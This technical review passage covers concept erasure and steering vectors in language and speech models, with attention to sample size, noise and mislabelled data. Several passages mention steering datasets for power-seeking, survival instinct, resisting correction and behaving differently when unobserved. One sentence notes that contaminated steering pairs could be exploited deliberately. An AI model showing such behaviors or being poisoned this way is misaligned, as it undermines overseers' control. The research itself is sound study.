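Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, used separate data to fit the eraser, train a linear classifier to recover the erased concept, and test that classifier. They repeated the experiment in which *LEACE* erased gender from BERT representations of biographies. The classifier recognised gender with 99.1% accuracy before erasure and 58.6% after it, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. Erasing profession lowered the accuracy of recognising it from 74.7% to 30.0%, exactly the share of the most common profession. Some linear information about profession could still remain, because when one profession is this common, a classifier can learn something about the others without ever changing its best guess.

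Erasure worked less well in a version of BERT that had been further trained to predict professions. Gender accuracy after erasure was 68.5%, although gender had been slightly harder to predict beforehand (96.1%). Profession accuracy was 38.0%. Naowarat and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have made the representations more redundant. A hidden distribution shift could also explain the result. If the model had already trained on the biographies used to fit the eraser, it may represent them differently from new ones. The eraser's estimates would then be wrong for new biographies, no matter how many biographies were used to fit it.

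The same study supports the earlier argument that the choice of covariance matrix doesn't affect linear leakage. A plain projection that removes the same directions as LEACE, without rescaling by the covariance, also left 58.6% for gender in ordinary BERT. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove more generally that if two projections send the same directions to zero, linear models trained on their outputs make identical predictions, provided that the loss has a unique minimum and training doesn't penalize large weights. Their eraser, SPLINCE, removes the same directions as LEACE but protects information about a second label. On the radiographs, He and colleagues found that linear attackers' results for SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.003 on new patients.

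### Speech: more speakers helped, but not enough

Naowarat and colleagues also erased speech sounds and speaker identity from the 768-dimensional representations of HuBERT, a speech model. They fitted the erasers on five hours of speech from 40 people, then trained and tested the attacker on 40 other people. Accuracy for the 39 speech sounds fell from 87.8% to 29.6%, far above the 7.8% from always guessing the most common sound. Five hours of speech contain hundreds of thousands of short frames, so this much remaining accuracy would be surprising if the frames were independent. The small number of speakers is probably the main limit, as it was for the brain recordings in the previous section.

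Speaker identity is a harder case because the eraser is fitted on different people from those it must hide. The attacker's accuracy fell only from 79.9% to 54.4%, where chance is 2.7%. When the researchers fitted the eraser on the attacker's own training data, accuracy dropped to 2.7%. The theorem guarantees this result, so it is little evidence of how well the eraser would protect against an attacker with other recordings.

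The researchers then fitted the eraser on a much larger set with 1,172 speakers and varied how many directions it removed. The last column of the table shows the error rate in recognising speech sounds, which was 12.2% before erasure.

| Speakers in the fitting data | Directions removed | Speaker accuracy | Speech-sound error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 54.4% | 12.5% |
| 1,172 | 40 | 39.7% | 12.4% |
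| 1,172 | 100 | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| 1,172 | 300 | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| 1,172 | 700 | 3.7% | 36.6% |

With 40 directions removed, more data reduced accuracy by about 15 percentage points. The larger set has both more speakers and more speech per speaker, so the comparison doesn't show which helped. Removing only 40 directions doesn't match the means of 1,172 speakers, even on the fitting data. An exact match would generally require removing all 768 dimensions, which leaves nothing. For a concept with an open-ended list of values, the user therefore has to accept some leakage or lose other information, however large the sample.

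### Small samples of text

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, varied the amount of fitting data. They trained a sentiment classifier on 100,000 tweets, used the older eraser SAL to remove the writer's dialect, and measured the gap in true positive rates between dialect groups. When dialect and sentiment were most strongly correlated, the gap was 0.40 without erasure. After erasure with the version of SAL that removes two directions, it was 0.18 with dialect labels for all the tweets and 0.17 with only 5,000 labels. In the three settings with weaker correlations, using the smaller sample changed the gap by at most 0.01.

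This is encouraging for fairness but doesn't show that 5,000 labels are enough to hide dialect. An attacker trying to detect dialect could use much more of the residual gap than a sentiment classifier does.

*C²U in RAG* (2026), on removing concepts from text-retrieval systems, compares its method with LEACE erasers fitted on even less data, 400 labelled rows each. If the representations had 768 dimensions and the groups were balanced, then by the weak-concept formula such an eraser would leave about two thirds of a squared gap of 4, and the best linear AUROC would fall only from 0.92 to 0.87.

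A small sample is less of a problem when the user only needs to clean the documents in it. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) erased the source or language of documents in collections of about 900 to 4,000 texts. It fitted LEACE on the same texts, so the means in each collection matched exactly. One test searched for the French or German counterpart of a Swiss court summary. With one mid-sized multilingual model, the correct document came first 17.8% of the time before erasure and 74.8% after it. Search quality hardly changed when some of the erasers were applied to other collections, but the paper didn't test whether source or language could still be detected there.

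An eraser can fail to help even on the data used to fit it if the groups are tiny. Fan and colleagues tried to erase the source of English news articles, but search results didn't improve. The articles came from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles each. The average of a few articles probably reflects their topics as much as the outlet's style, so erasing the differences between outlets also removes content needed for search. Fan and colleagues suggest merging similar outlets into broader categories first.

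## Experiments on how many and how clean examples a steering vector needs

Researchers who steer language models often fit their vectors to a few hundred examples, far fewer than the experiments on faces and radiographs used. They check whether vectors fitted to different samples point in the same direction, or whether the model's behavior changes, rather than training an attacker on the steered representations.

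### What sampling noise does to the vector

A steering vector is an estimate of the difference between two mean representations. The usual method, contrastive activation addition, uses pairs of examples, such as the same question followed by two opposite answers. The researcher records each example's representation at one layer, usually at the last token.

As before, the estimate is the true gap plus sampling noise, δ̂ = δ + ξ. Without whitening, each group adds to the expected squared length its total variance, the trace tr(Σ), divided by its number of examples:

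E|δ̂|² = |δ|² + tr(Σ₁)/n₁ + tr(Σ₀)/n₀

A finite sample therefore makes the estimated vector δ̂ too long on average. It also changes the vector's direction. If the variance is spread over many directions, nearly all of the noise is at right angles to the true vector δ, so the cosine between δ̂ and δ is about |δ|/|δ̂|. Suppose the true gap δ has length 2 and the variances within each group add up to 60.

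| Examples per group | Typical length | Cosine with the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 2.03 | 0.985 |

The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula. Anderson and Phillips (2025) point out in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* that a sample with fewer examples than dimensions can still give an accurate mean if the total variance is small.

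Pairing the examples usually reduces the noise, because whatever the shared question adds to both representations cancels in the difference. With m pairs, the expected squared length of the noise is T/m, where T is the trace of the covariance of the within-pair differences. For unrelated examples, T is tr(Σ₁) + tr(Σ₀).

### How quickly the direction settles

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Braun (2025), measured how stable a steering vector becomes as the number of pairs used to compute it grows. It used 36 datasets of questions about an assistant's behavior and personality, and the 13th layer of Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then computed vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawing 25 subsets of each size. For most datasets, the average cosine similarity between the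 subset vectors and the reference exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are usually enough for a stable vector.

The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which inflates the cosine because both vectors contain some of the same noise. For a subset of m pairs, the expected cosine is about

√[(|δ|² + T/500) / (|δ|² + T/m)]

For a behavior with no mean gap, where the vectors would be pure noise, this formula still gives a cosine of 0.45 at 100 pairs and 0.55 at 150. The inflation is smaller at high cosines. A measured cosine of 0.90 at 100 pairs corresponds to about 0.87 with the true gap and 0.85 with a reference from 500 fresh pairs. For a measured 0.95 at 150 pairs, the corresponding values are 0.93 and 0.91. Braun's conclusion about direction therefore holds up fairly well, but reaching a given accuracy takes somewhat more data than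 the curves suggest.

*Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) compares steering vectors extracted from language models before and after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.989 to 0.998 for 8-bit weights and 0.945 to 0.990 for 4-bit weights. Here too, both vectors in each comparison came from the same contrast pairs, so the high cosines are good evidence that quantization hardly changes the direction, but they don't measure how accurately the pairs determine it.

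Splitting the data in half avoids the overlap. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) did this for emotions in a speech model, using recordings of ten speakers. The "angry" vectors from the two halves had a cosine of only 0.65, while "angry" from one half and "surprise" from the other had a cosine of 0.60. For "happy", the cosine between halves was 0.60 with "happy" and 0.59 with "surprise". When both vectors came from all ten speakers, roughly a third of the similarity between different emotions was due to the shared voices.

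The cosine between vectors computed from two halves of the data understates the accuracy of the full vector, because both half-data vectors are noisy. If their cosine is c, the vector from all the data has a cosine of about √(2c/(1 + c)) with the true gap. For c = 0.65 this is 0.89, if the speakers are a random sample of the people the vector will be used on.

Braun also found that vectors converge faster for behaviors that are easier to steer. In those datasets, the differences within individual pairs point in more similar directions, so T is small relative to |δ|², which explains the faster convergence under the noise formula.

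### A high cosine can leave a large gap

If the noise ξ is perpendicular to the true gap δ, a cosine of 0.95 between the estimated direction and δ means that the noise is a third as long as δ. Translation with a perfect gate then leaves a gap equal to the noise, a third of the original length, and erasing the estimated direction leaves 31%. If the groups are Gaussian and start four standard deviations apart in whitened coordinates, the best linear score still has an AUROC of 0.81 after erasure. A cosine of 0.99 lowers this to 0.66, and lowering it to 0.55 requires a cosine of 0.999.

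These figures are optimistic for Braun's vectors, because the thesis measured cosines in the original coordinates, where errors along low-variance directions hardly affect the cosine. A linear classifier can rescale the coordinates, so these small errors can help separate the groups as much as large errors elsewhere. In whitened coordinates, 150 independent examples per group in Llama 2 7B's 4,096 dimensions give a squared noise length of about 55. After translation, an attacker who knows the residual gap could separate Gaussian groups almost perfectly. Even if pairing cancelled 90% of this squared length, the AUROC would be 0.95.

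So 150 pairs can be plenty for a stable steering vector and far too few for matching the means.

### More examples allow stronger steering

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviors, including personality traits, deception, writing styles and imitations of public figures. For each behavior, their standard dataset paired each of 20 questions with five prompts that encourage the behavior and five that don't, which gives 200 examples. To study how the amount of data affects behavior, they varied the number of examples and tried steering strengths from 1 to 10. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the answers expressed the behavior.

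With small samples, expression of the target behavior peaked at low steering strengths. With larger samples, it kept growing at higher strengths, and answer quality collapsed at a higher strength than before. The raw difference between the positive and negative averages became shorter as the sample grew, yet steering improved. Bas and Novak plot this pattern for only one persona, a vegan, so it is unclear how much the best strength varies between behaviors.

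The noise formula predicts both results. In the table above, going from 10 to 1,000 examples per group halves the vector's length. The part along the true gap stays the same on average, while the random part shrinks from 1.7 times the length of the true gap to 0.17 times. Users can therefore multiply the vector by a larger number before the random part pushes the representations far away from the intended direction. A steering strength tuned on a small sample may also be too low for a vector fitted to a larger one.

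Steering some behaviors takes very little data. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) examines reasoning models that often fail to finish their answers after pruning, which removes some of their weights. Steering vectors from 50 examples per class worked about as well as vectors from 100 or from the full dataset. For one 7-billion-parameter model with 60% of its weights removed, steering raised the share of coding answers that finished from 34.2% to between 52.9% and 57.6%, depending on the sample size.

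Steering methods that use a covariance matrix need more examples. Gaintseva and colleagues estimated the matrix for Llama 2 7B using different numbers of prompts, from 100 to 20,000, and the results largely stabilised at around 5,000. They used 50,000 in their main experiments. The covariance doesn't depend on the concept, so the user has to compute it only once per model.

None of these experiments tests guardedness, and adding the same vector to every input wouldn't create it, because the gap between the class means stays the same. A vector can also pass a behavioral test despite errors that an attacker could exploit, because much of its random part may have little effect on later layers.

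### Predicting which vectors will work

The accuracy of a vector's direction depends on the size of the gap relative to the noise. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measure this with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |δ̂|² / (tr(Σ₁) + tr(Σ₀))

Across 38 datasets and six models, the SNR had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which is how much the model's preference for the desired answer rises per unit of steering strength. In simulated data with a known true direction, the SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions. The noise formula predicts a close relationship here because every simulated vector came from 400 pairs.

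Bas and Novak found no such relationship. Across their 50 behaviors, the correlation between the separation of the examples and the success of steering was −0.045. But they didn't divide the separation by the spread within the groups, and a long vector can be mostly noise. They also measured success by scoring written answers, while Bhattarai and Alhanai measured the change per multiple of the unnormalised vector. A longer vector pushes further at the same multiple, so part of Bhattarai and Alhanai's correlation may reflect length.

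The SNR also gives a rough sample-size rule, though Bhattarai and Alhanai don't derive one. For n independent examples per group, reaching a cosine of c with the true gap takes about

n = c² / ((1 − c²) · SNR)

With an SNR of 0.05, reaching a cosine of 0.95 takes about 185 examples per group, and reaching 0.99 takes about 985. The formula uses the true SNR, but the measured SNR is higher by about 1/n on average. A measured SNR of 0.01 from 100 examples per group is therefore about what we would expect even if the behavior had no mean gap. For paired data, T should replace the sum of the traces, and the correction changes accordingly.

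Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove a related rule for vectors that separate examples of a concept from random inputs. If the vector is a difference of means, its variance is tr(Σ₀)/N, where N is the number of random inputs. In their experiments on images, tables, text and image-text models, with N from 10 to 300, the variance fell roughly as 1/N. For steering, they recommend making N as large as is practical.

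The rule covers only part of the error because it treats the concept examples as fixed. In one widely used image collection, concepts average about 50 examples. With the numbers in the table above, 50 concept examples limit the cosine to 0.88 even with unlimited random inputs. Repeated runs would produce nearly identical vectors with the same error.

A confidence interval can include this error if the researcher repeatedly draws new examples of both kinds and recomputes the vector. Bhandari and Wade did so five times for each model and level of quantization to compare how much steering towards a given sentiment lowers accuracy on arithmetic problems. The drop in accuracy with 8-bit weights differed from that with full precision by −0.010 (90% interval −0.026 to 0.007). Each repetition also used new test questions, so the interval doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from the vector.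 Bhattarai and Alhanai report intervals from 5,000 bootstrap samples, but these are for the correlations between datasets, not for the individual vectors.

### Mislabelled and irrelevant examples

More data reduces random noise but doesn't correct systematic errors in the examples. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) replaced or relabelled up to 40% of the pairs in steering datasets. They tested six behaviors, such as power-seeking and survival instinct, on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They computed each vector from 800 pairs and scored it by the average difference between the model's preferences for the two answers to each of 200 test questions.

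Steering still worked when 10 to 20% of the pairs contained bad data, but could deteriorate sharply beyond that. The effect of bad data depended on the kind of error.

Random strings of characters did little harm. They have no consistent difference between their positive and negative versions, so if they make up a share c of the pairs, the expected vector is (1 − c)δ. In the experiments, the vector likewise became shorter and its direction barely changed.

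Swapping the labels in a fraction c of the pairs shortens the vector more, to (1 − 2c)δ, because each swapped pair cancels a correct one. With 40% of the pairs swapped, a fifth of the length remains. Anderson and colleagues again found that the length changed a lot and the direction only a little. They note that tuning the steering strength would compensate for most of the damage.

Label errors affect mean-matching translation and erasure differently. Randomly swapping 10% of the labels shrinks the estimated difference between class means by 20%, so translation leaves 20% of the gap even with unlimited data. Erasure uses only the direction of that difference, which random label errors don't bias. They do make the estimated direction noisier, because the difference shrinks while the sampling noise stays about the same.

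Pairs that illustrate a different behavior are more harmful because they change the vector's direction. If a fraction c of the pairs has gap δ′ instead of δ, the expected vector is (1 − c)δ + cδ′. For instance, Anderson and colleagues found a cosine of −0.67 between the vectors for cooperating with other AI systems and for resisting correction. If both gaps are equally long and 30% of the pairs illustrate the other behavior, the combined vector has a cosine of 0.91 with the intended vector, and its component in the intended direction is half as long as that vector. Erasing the combined vector in whitened coordinates would leave 41% of the intended gap. In the experiments, such pairs weakened the intended behavior and often strengthened the other one, an effect that someone could exploit deliberately.

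When the two behaviors were similar, the intended behavior changed less and sometimes became stronger, so a user who tests only that behavior might miss the contamination.

Anderson and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with 8,068 pairs instead of 800. The results varied less between runs, but the contamination did about as much damage as before. Contamination acts like a distribution shift because the fitting data represent the wrong population.

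### When a robust mean helps

A robust mean limits the influence of unusual examples. Anderson and colleagues had the most success with the Lee–Valiant estimator. To find a rough centre, the version Anderson and Phillips describe splits half of the data into ten batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the ten averages in every coordinate. It then discards the points furthest from that centre, up to the share of bad data the user expects, and uses the remaining points from the other half to correct the centre.

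When up to 30% of the examples were random text, steering with this estimator was indistinguishable from steering with clean data. The estimator also reversed most of the damage from swapped labels, mainly by restoring the vector's length, except when 40% of the labels were swapped. On clean datasets it made almost no difference.

The estimator also helped when the unwanted pairs came from an opposing behavior, but it was unreliable when they came from a similar one. For example, when power-seeking pairs contaminated a wealth-seeking dataset, it discarded correct examples and moved the vector closer to power-seeking.

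Most other robust means did little better than the ordinary average. One of them, quantum entropy scoring, was the best method for roughly Gaussian data in the earlier study by Anderson and Phillips, but it often found no outliers in the steering data. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the representations aren't Gaussian enough and have too many dimensions for the number of examples. For Gaussian-like data, the theory behind such methods requires on the order of d/ε² examples, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the share of bad data. With 4,096 dimensions and 10% bad data, that is about 410,000 examples, up to a constant.

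High dimensions also make mislabelled examples hard to spot by their distance from the mean. In whitened coordinates with d = 4,096, a typical example lies 64 standard deviations from its own group's mean. If the two groups' means are four standard deviations apart, a typical mislabelled example lies 64.1 standard deviations from the mean of the group it was assigned to. The success of the Lee–Valiant estimator suggests that the groups in these datasets are much further apart relative to their spread.

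Correctly labelled examples can also contain irrelevant features, such as a topic that happens to be more common in one group. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to filter these out with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a representation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The method keeps the features whose average activation differs most between the groups and computes the steering vector from those. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best setting raised the success rate for five of six behaviors, for example from 16% to 26% for sycophancy, and lowered it from 34% to 32% for refusal. Some of these gains could be due to chance, because there were only 50 test prompts per behavior and the results are for the best of four settings.

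The filter keeps any feature that differs strongly between the groups, even an irrelevant one. The filtered vector also no longer equals the difference between the sample means, so translating by it would not match the means exactly, even on the fitting data.

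## Experiments that apply steering outside the fitting distribution

The steering experiments described so far mostly tested vectors on the same kind of questions they were fitted on. In practice, people fit a steering map on one kind of text and then apply it to whatever the model reads or writes. Studies of this situation mainly score the model's behavior and rarely check how much of the mean gap remains.

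### From complete comments to half-written sentences

The toxicity experiment by Singh and colleagues is the closest to the theory because it used both mean-matching translation and mean-and-covariance matching. They fitted the two maps for GPT-2 large on the last layer's representation of each comment's final token, using equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. But they applied the maps at every step of generation, with the nearest-mean gate described earlier.

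The experiment tested the maps on 10,000 non-toxic sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts collection. The model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each opening, and an online classifier rated each one's toxicity. The table shows the rating of the most toxic continuation for each opening, averaged over all openings, along with the probability of toxic text and the perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises when the edit damages the model's ability to predict ordinary language.

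| Map | Gate | Worst continuation | Probability of toxic text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.39 | 0.25 | 22.6 |
| Means | Yes | 0.33 | 0.16 | 22.7 |
| Means and covariances | Yes | 0.29 | 0.09 | 24.2 |
| Means | No | 0.28 | 0.11 | 23.7 |
| Means and covariances | No | 0.17 | 0.03 | 54.0 |

With the gate, both maps reduced toxicity, but by less than the best competing method, which reached 0.21 for the worst continuation and 0.02 for the probability of toxic text.

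The design can't show whether the mismatch between complete comments and single generation steps made the maps less effective, as Singh and colleagues suggested, because several things changed at once. The researchers fitted the maps on states from the ends of human-written comments but applied them to states in the middle of text the model was generating. The label's meaning also changed, because the last state of a toxic comment follows text that is already toxic, whereas a detoxifier has to change the state just before the first toxic word. The researchers didn't fit a comparison map on states from generation or measure the mean gap during generation. Estimation error may have contributed too, since a covariance matrix for the model's 1,280 dimensions has about 820,000 distinct entries.

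The gate may also have limited the reduction in toxicity, probably by leaving many harmful states unedited. Without it, the same maps with the same mismatch reduced toxicity much further, although perplexity more than doubled with the covariance map. But the mismatch may also explain the gate's mistakes, because a boundary halfway between two groups of comment endings can be in the wrong place for states in mid-sentence. Separating these causes would require refitting the gate and the map, one at a time, on labelled states from generation.

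Covariance matching could have an advantage here even without a shift. The model computes each candidate token's score as a linear function of its last hidden state, after a final normalisation step. If the normalised states have exactly the same mean in the steered and non-toxic groups, every token has the same average score in both. But probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so a token's average probability also depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose the model chooses between a swear word and a neutral word, and the swear word's score is on average 8 lower in both groups. If the standard deviation of this difference is 1 in the non-toxic group and 2 in the steered group, the swear word is on average about four times as likely in the steered group.

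### The dialect experiment tests biased data, not a shift

Singh and colleagues ran a dialect experiment on several subsets of tweets. Half of the tweets in each subset were in African-American English and half in Standard American English, and half of all tweets were positive. The share of African-American English tweets that were positive ranged from 50% to 95% across subsets. Singh and colleagues steered the Llama 2 7B representations of Standard American English tweets towards those of African-American English tweets and trained a sentiment classifier for each subset.

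This would test distribution shift if they had fitted the map once and applied it to every mix. The paper doesn't state whether they refitted it for each mix, but the sentiment classifier's accuracy strongly suggests the answer.

If dialect and sentiment are unrelated, the mean gap between the dialects has no sentiment component. In the 95% mix, the gap includes 90% of the difference between positive and negative tweets. A translation refitted to this mix moves the mostly negative Standard American English tweets most of the way towards positive sentiment, which makes sentiment hard to predict. A translation fitted to the balanced mix would leave sentiment intact. For Gaussian groups, the accuracy in the balanced mix is enough to calculate the expected result in each case.

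| Positive share in African-American English | Gap in true positive rates, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Predicted accuracy after a refitted translation | Predicted accuracy after a fixed translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 → 0.047 | 0.845 → 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| 75% | 0.108 → 0.031 | 0.878 → 0.756 | 0.755 | 0.845 |
| 85% | 0.146 → 0.009 | 0.888 → 0.710 | 0.670 | 0.845 |
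| 95% | 0.193 → 0.069 | 0.907 → 0.647 | 0.562 | 0.845 |

The measured accuracies fall steeply, as they should if the researchers refitted the map for every mix. They fall less than predicted in the most unbalanced mixes, perhaps because an imperfect gate leaves some information about dialect, from which the classifier can guess the sentiment. (The paper's main text gives somewhat different accuracies from its appendix, but they show the same steep fall.)

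So the experiment very probably tests how well steering works when the training data is biased. It works reasonably well by the fairness measure, since the gap in true positive rates no longer grows steadily with the bias. But as with chest tubes and collapsed lungs, steering also removes information about the associated label.

### The same questions with different prompts

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, changed the prompt but kept the questions the same. They steered two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, with ungated vectors. Their 40 datasets consist mostly of multiple-choice questions about a model's opinions, personality and attitudes towards people and other AI systems. They used 400 of the 1,000 questions in a typical dataset to fit the vector and 500 to test it.

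Steerability here is the slope of a straight line fitted to the model's average preference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The preference is the score of the answer that matches the behavior minus the score of the other answer, so a negative slope means that the vector steers the model away from the behavior on average.

The four shifts use prompts with an added sentence that encourages or discourages the behavior. For example, in the dataset about whether the model believes it is unobserved, one sentence tells the model that it believes humans are watching it. In two of the shifts, the vector was fitted with a neutral prompt and applied when the user's message contained one of these sentences. In the other two, the fitting prompt encouraged the behavior and the test prompt discouraged it, or the reverse.

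The researchers compared each transferred vector with one fitted under the new prompt, which is a behavioral version of the refitting test for distribution shift. The comparison is fair because both vectors were fitted on the same number of questions. The researchers also rescaled the vectors to the same length, so the comparison tests only whether the direction transfers, although translation also requires the length to transfer.

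Vectors that worked well under the original prompt usually worked under the new ones. The rank correlation between steerability with and without a shift was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. On average, steerability was lower after the shift, especially for Qwen. The correlations don't measure the size of this drop, since a rank correlation would be 1 even if every vector lost half of its effect.

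Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly. The difference in unsteered behavior had a rank correlation of −0.26 (Llama) and −0.46 (Qwen) with relative steerability, which is the transferred vector's steerability divided by the refitted vector's. Tan and colleagues point out that this is awkward because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

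The same difference in behavior correlated much more strongly (−0.63 and −0.86) with the cosine between the vectors fitted under the two prompts. This cosine is the closest the study comes to measuring a mean gap. Each vector is the sample mean gap under its own prompt, so the cosine measures how much the gap's direction differs between prompts. Prompts that change the model's behavior more also appear to change this direction more. The weaker correlation with relative steerability suggests that a vector can often still steer after the gap's direction has changed. However, relative steerability is a ratio of two slopes, and noise in that ratio could also weaken the correlation.

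Many of the failures occurred without any shift. With the original prompt, the vectors for several datasets pushed the model away from the intended answer on almost half of the questions. The answer format explains part of this. Steering worked better on one dataset when the intended answer was labeled "B", and on another when it was labeled "A". Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the fitting data, which keeps a general preference for "A" out of the vector but can't make the model respond to the vector equally strongly under both labels.

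### What predicts an unreliable vector

Braun looked for the causes of these failures using the same Llama model and 36 datasets as the convergence experiment described earlier. Steering moved about a third of all test questions the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% in individual datasets.

Two properties of the fitting data predicted which vectors would be reliable: how closely the differences within individual pairs align with the steering vector, and how many standard deviations separate the positive and negative examples along that direction. Both had statistically significant rank correlations with the average effect of steering and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way.

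The vector lengths roughly indicate how much the first property varies. A typical pair difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. Because pair differences within each dataset have fairly similar lengths, the average cosine between a pair difference and the steering vector is roughly the inverse of this ratio. The average cosine is therefore about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least steerable. Across prompt formats, steering moved 9.5% to 22.5% of the questions the wrong way in the six most steerable datasets and around half in the six least steerable.

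Braun also projected the examples onto directions found by two linear classifiers. These directions separated the classes with little or no overlap, even in the least steerable datasets. This is weak evidence that they would separate new inputs, because the classifiers were fit to 1,000 representations with 4,096 dimensions each. With fewer points than dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any assignment of labels.

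### Vectors from seven prompt formats

The thesis also tests steering across prompt formats. Braun fitted vectors to seven versions of each dataset, which differed in whether the prompt already included the answer, whether an instruction asked for the behavior, and whether five worked examples came first. Each vector was fitted to 250 pairs. The 500 test questions always had the same plain format, so six of the seven vectors were tested on a format they had not been fitted to.

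The vectors' directions differed between formats, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. Most of this difference comes from the formats rather than sampling error, because vectors fitted to different random samples of 200 to 500 examples in one format had cosines above 0.99. One likely reason is that the activations come from the point where the model is choosing an answer if the prompt doesn't include one, and from just afterwards if it does.

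Mean matching would fail badly at a cosine of 0.07. Suppose the mean gaps in two formats are equally long and have this cosine in whitened coordinates. An eraser fitted in one format would leave 99.8% of the gap in the other, and a translation with a perfect gate would make that gap 36% longer. Braun measured the cosines in the original coordinates, so these percentages are only illustrative.

The choice of format hardly mattered for steering. The vectors fitted in all seven formats shifted the average preference in the intended direction, and none was consistently better than the others, even though testing in the plain format might have favoured the vector fitted in it. The share of questions that moved the wrong way was between 29% and 43%. Datasets that were easy to steer with one format were usually easy with the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of formats. But the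 vectors often succeeded on different questions, and for some pairs of formats the correlation across individual questions was negative.

Braun concludes that the unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents the behavior, and that better training data probably can't fix it. This is plausible, but the evidence is narrow because all seven formats use the same multiple-choice questions and the thesis examines only one model.

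### MidSteer moves one concept towards another

MidSteer, the method that Gaintseva and colleagues introduced in 2026, replaces one concept with another, such as toxicity with helpfulness. Like LEACE, it applies a single affine map to all inputs and needs no gate. Let c₁ be the covariance between the representation and the label of the source concept, and c₂ the same for the target concept. MidSteer makes the smallest change after which the source label has covariance c₂ with the representation. For one pair of concepts, the map is

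f(x) = x + β(c₂ − c₁) · [c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁]

The steering strength β is 1 in the basic version. Setting c₂ to zero gives LEACE, while setting it to −c₁ gives LEACE-Switch, which reverses the mean gap between inputs with and without the concept.

MidSteer doesn't generally make the means equal. A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows what happens to the gap between the source group and the target group if they are equally common. The map multiplies this gap by

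1 − β(1 − κ), with κ = [c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₂] / [c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁]

κ measures how much the two concepts overlap in whitened coordinates. If κ is zero, the basic version matches the two groups' means exactly, because it moves the source group's mean onto the target group's mean without changing the latter. If κ is 0.5, half of the gap between the means remains.

Experiments with the image generator SDXL are consistent with this. If the concepts of horses and motorcycles hardly overlap, steering that turns horses into motorcycles should not change the images generated from prompts for motorcycles. On these prompts, a measure of how well the images match the word "motorcycle" stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer at strength 1. It fell to 53.3 with LEACE-Switch and to 52.9 with a plain reflection along the steering vector, because both methods also turn motorcycles into horses.

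Gaintseva and colleagues tested the switch from toxicity to helpfulness on Llama 2 7B Chat, using toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They estimated the covariances with the concepts from 1,000 examples. Automatic classifiers rated the output's toxicity and helpfulness, and a language model scored from 0 to 10 how well the steered model could still write about unrelated concepts.

| Method | Strength | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts |
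|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
| Plain reflection | 5 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
| LEACE-Switch | 5 | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 3 | 0.309 | 0.117 | 8.50 |
| MidSteer | 5 | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 |

MidSteer reduced toxicity by about a quarter without making the model less helpful, but it didn't raise the helpfulness score either, even though helpfulness was the target concept.

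The best result came at a strength of 5, which almost certainly doesn't match the means. If κ is zero, this strength multiplies the gap between the means by −4, so the toxic group's mean ends up on the other side of the helpful group's, four times as far away as it started. The means would match only if κ were 0.8, which is implausible for two concepts as different as toxicity and helpfulness.

The experiment doesn't measure how much harm a shift does, because it doesn't compare fitting data from matching and mismatched sources. But the method creates a shift of its own. Gaintseva and colleagues edit the output of every self-attention layer but compute the overall covariance matrix only once per model, before any editing. From the second edited layer on, the map therefore receives representations that earlier edits have changed. An outdated covariance matrix alone would do limited harm, as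 it does for LEACE. Outdated values of c₁ and c₂ would be worse, because the covariance with the source label would then differ from its target. Fitting the layers one after another, each on the output of the model as edited so far, would avoid this problem.

### Steering can work without matching the means

The experiments largely support the objection that none of this matters to someone who only wants to change a model's behavior. In Singh and colleagues' toxicity experiment, the ungated translation leaves the mean gap unchanged but reduced toxicity more than the gated one. The vectors Braun fitted in different formats implied different mean gaps but worked about equally well. MidSteer worked best when it overshot.

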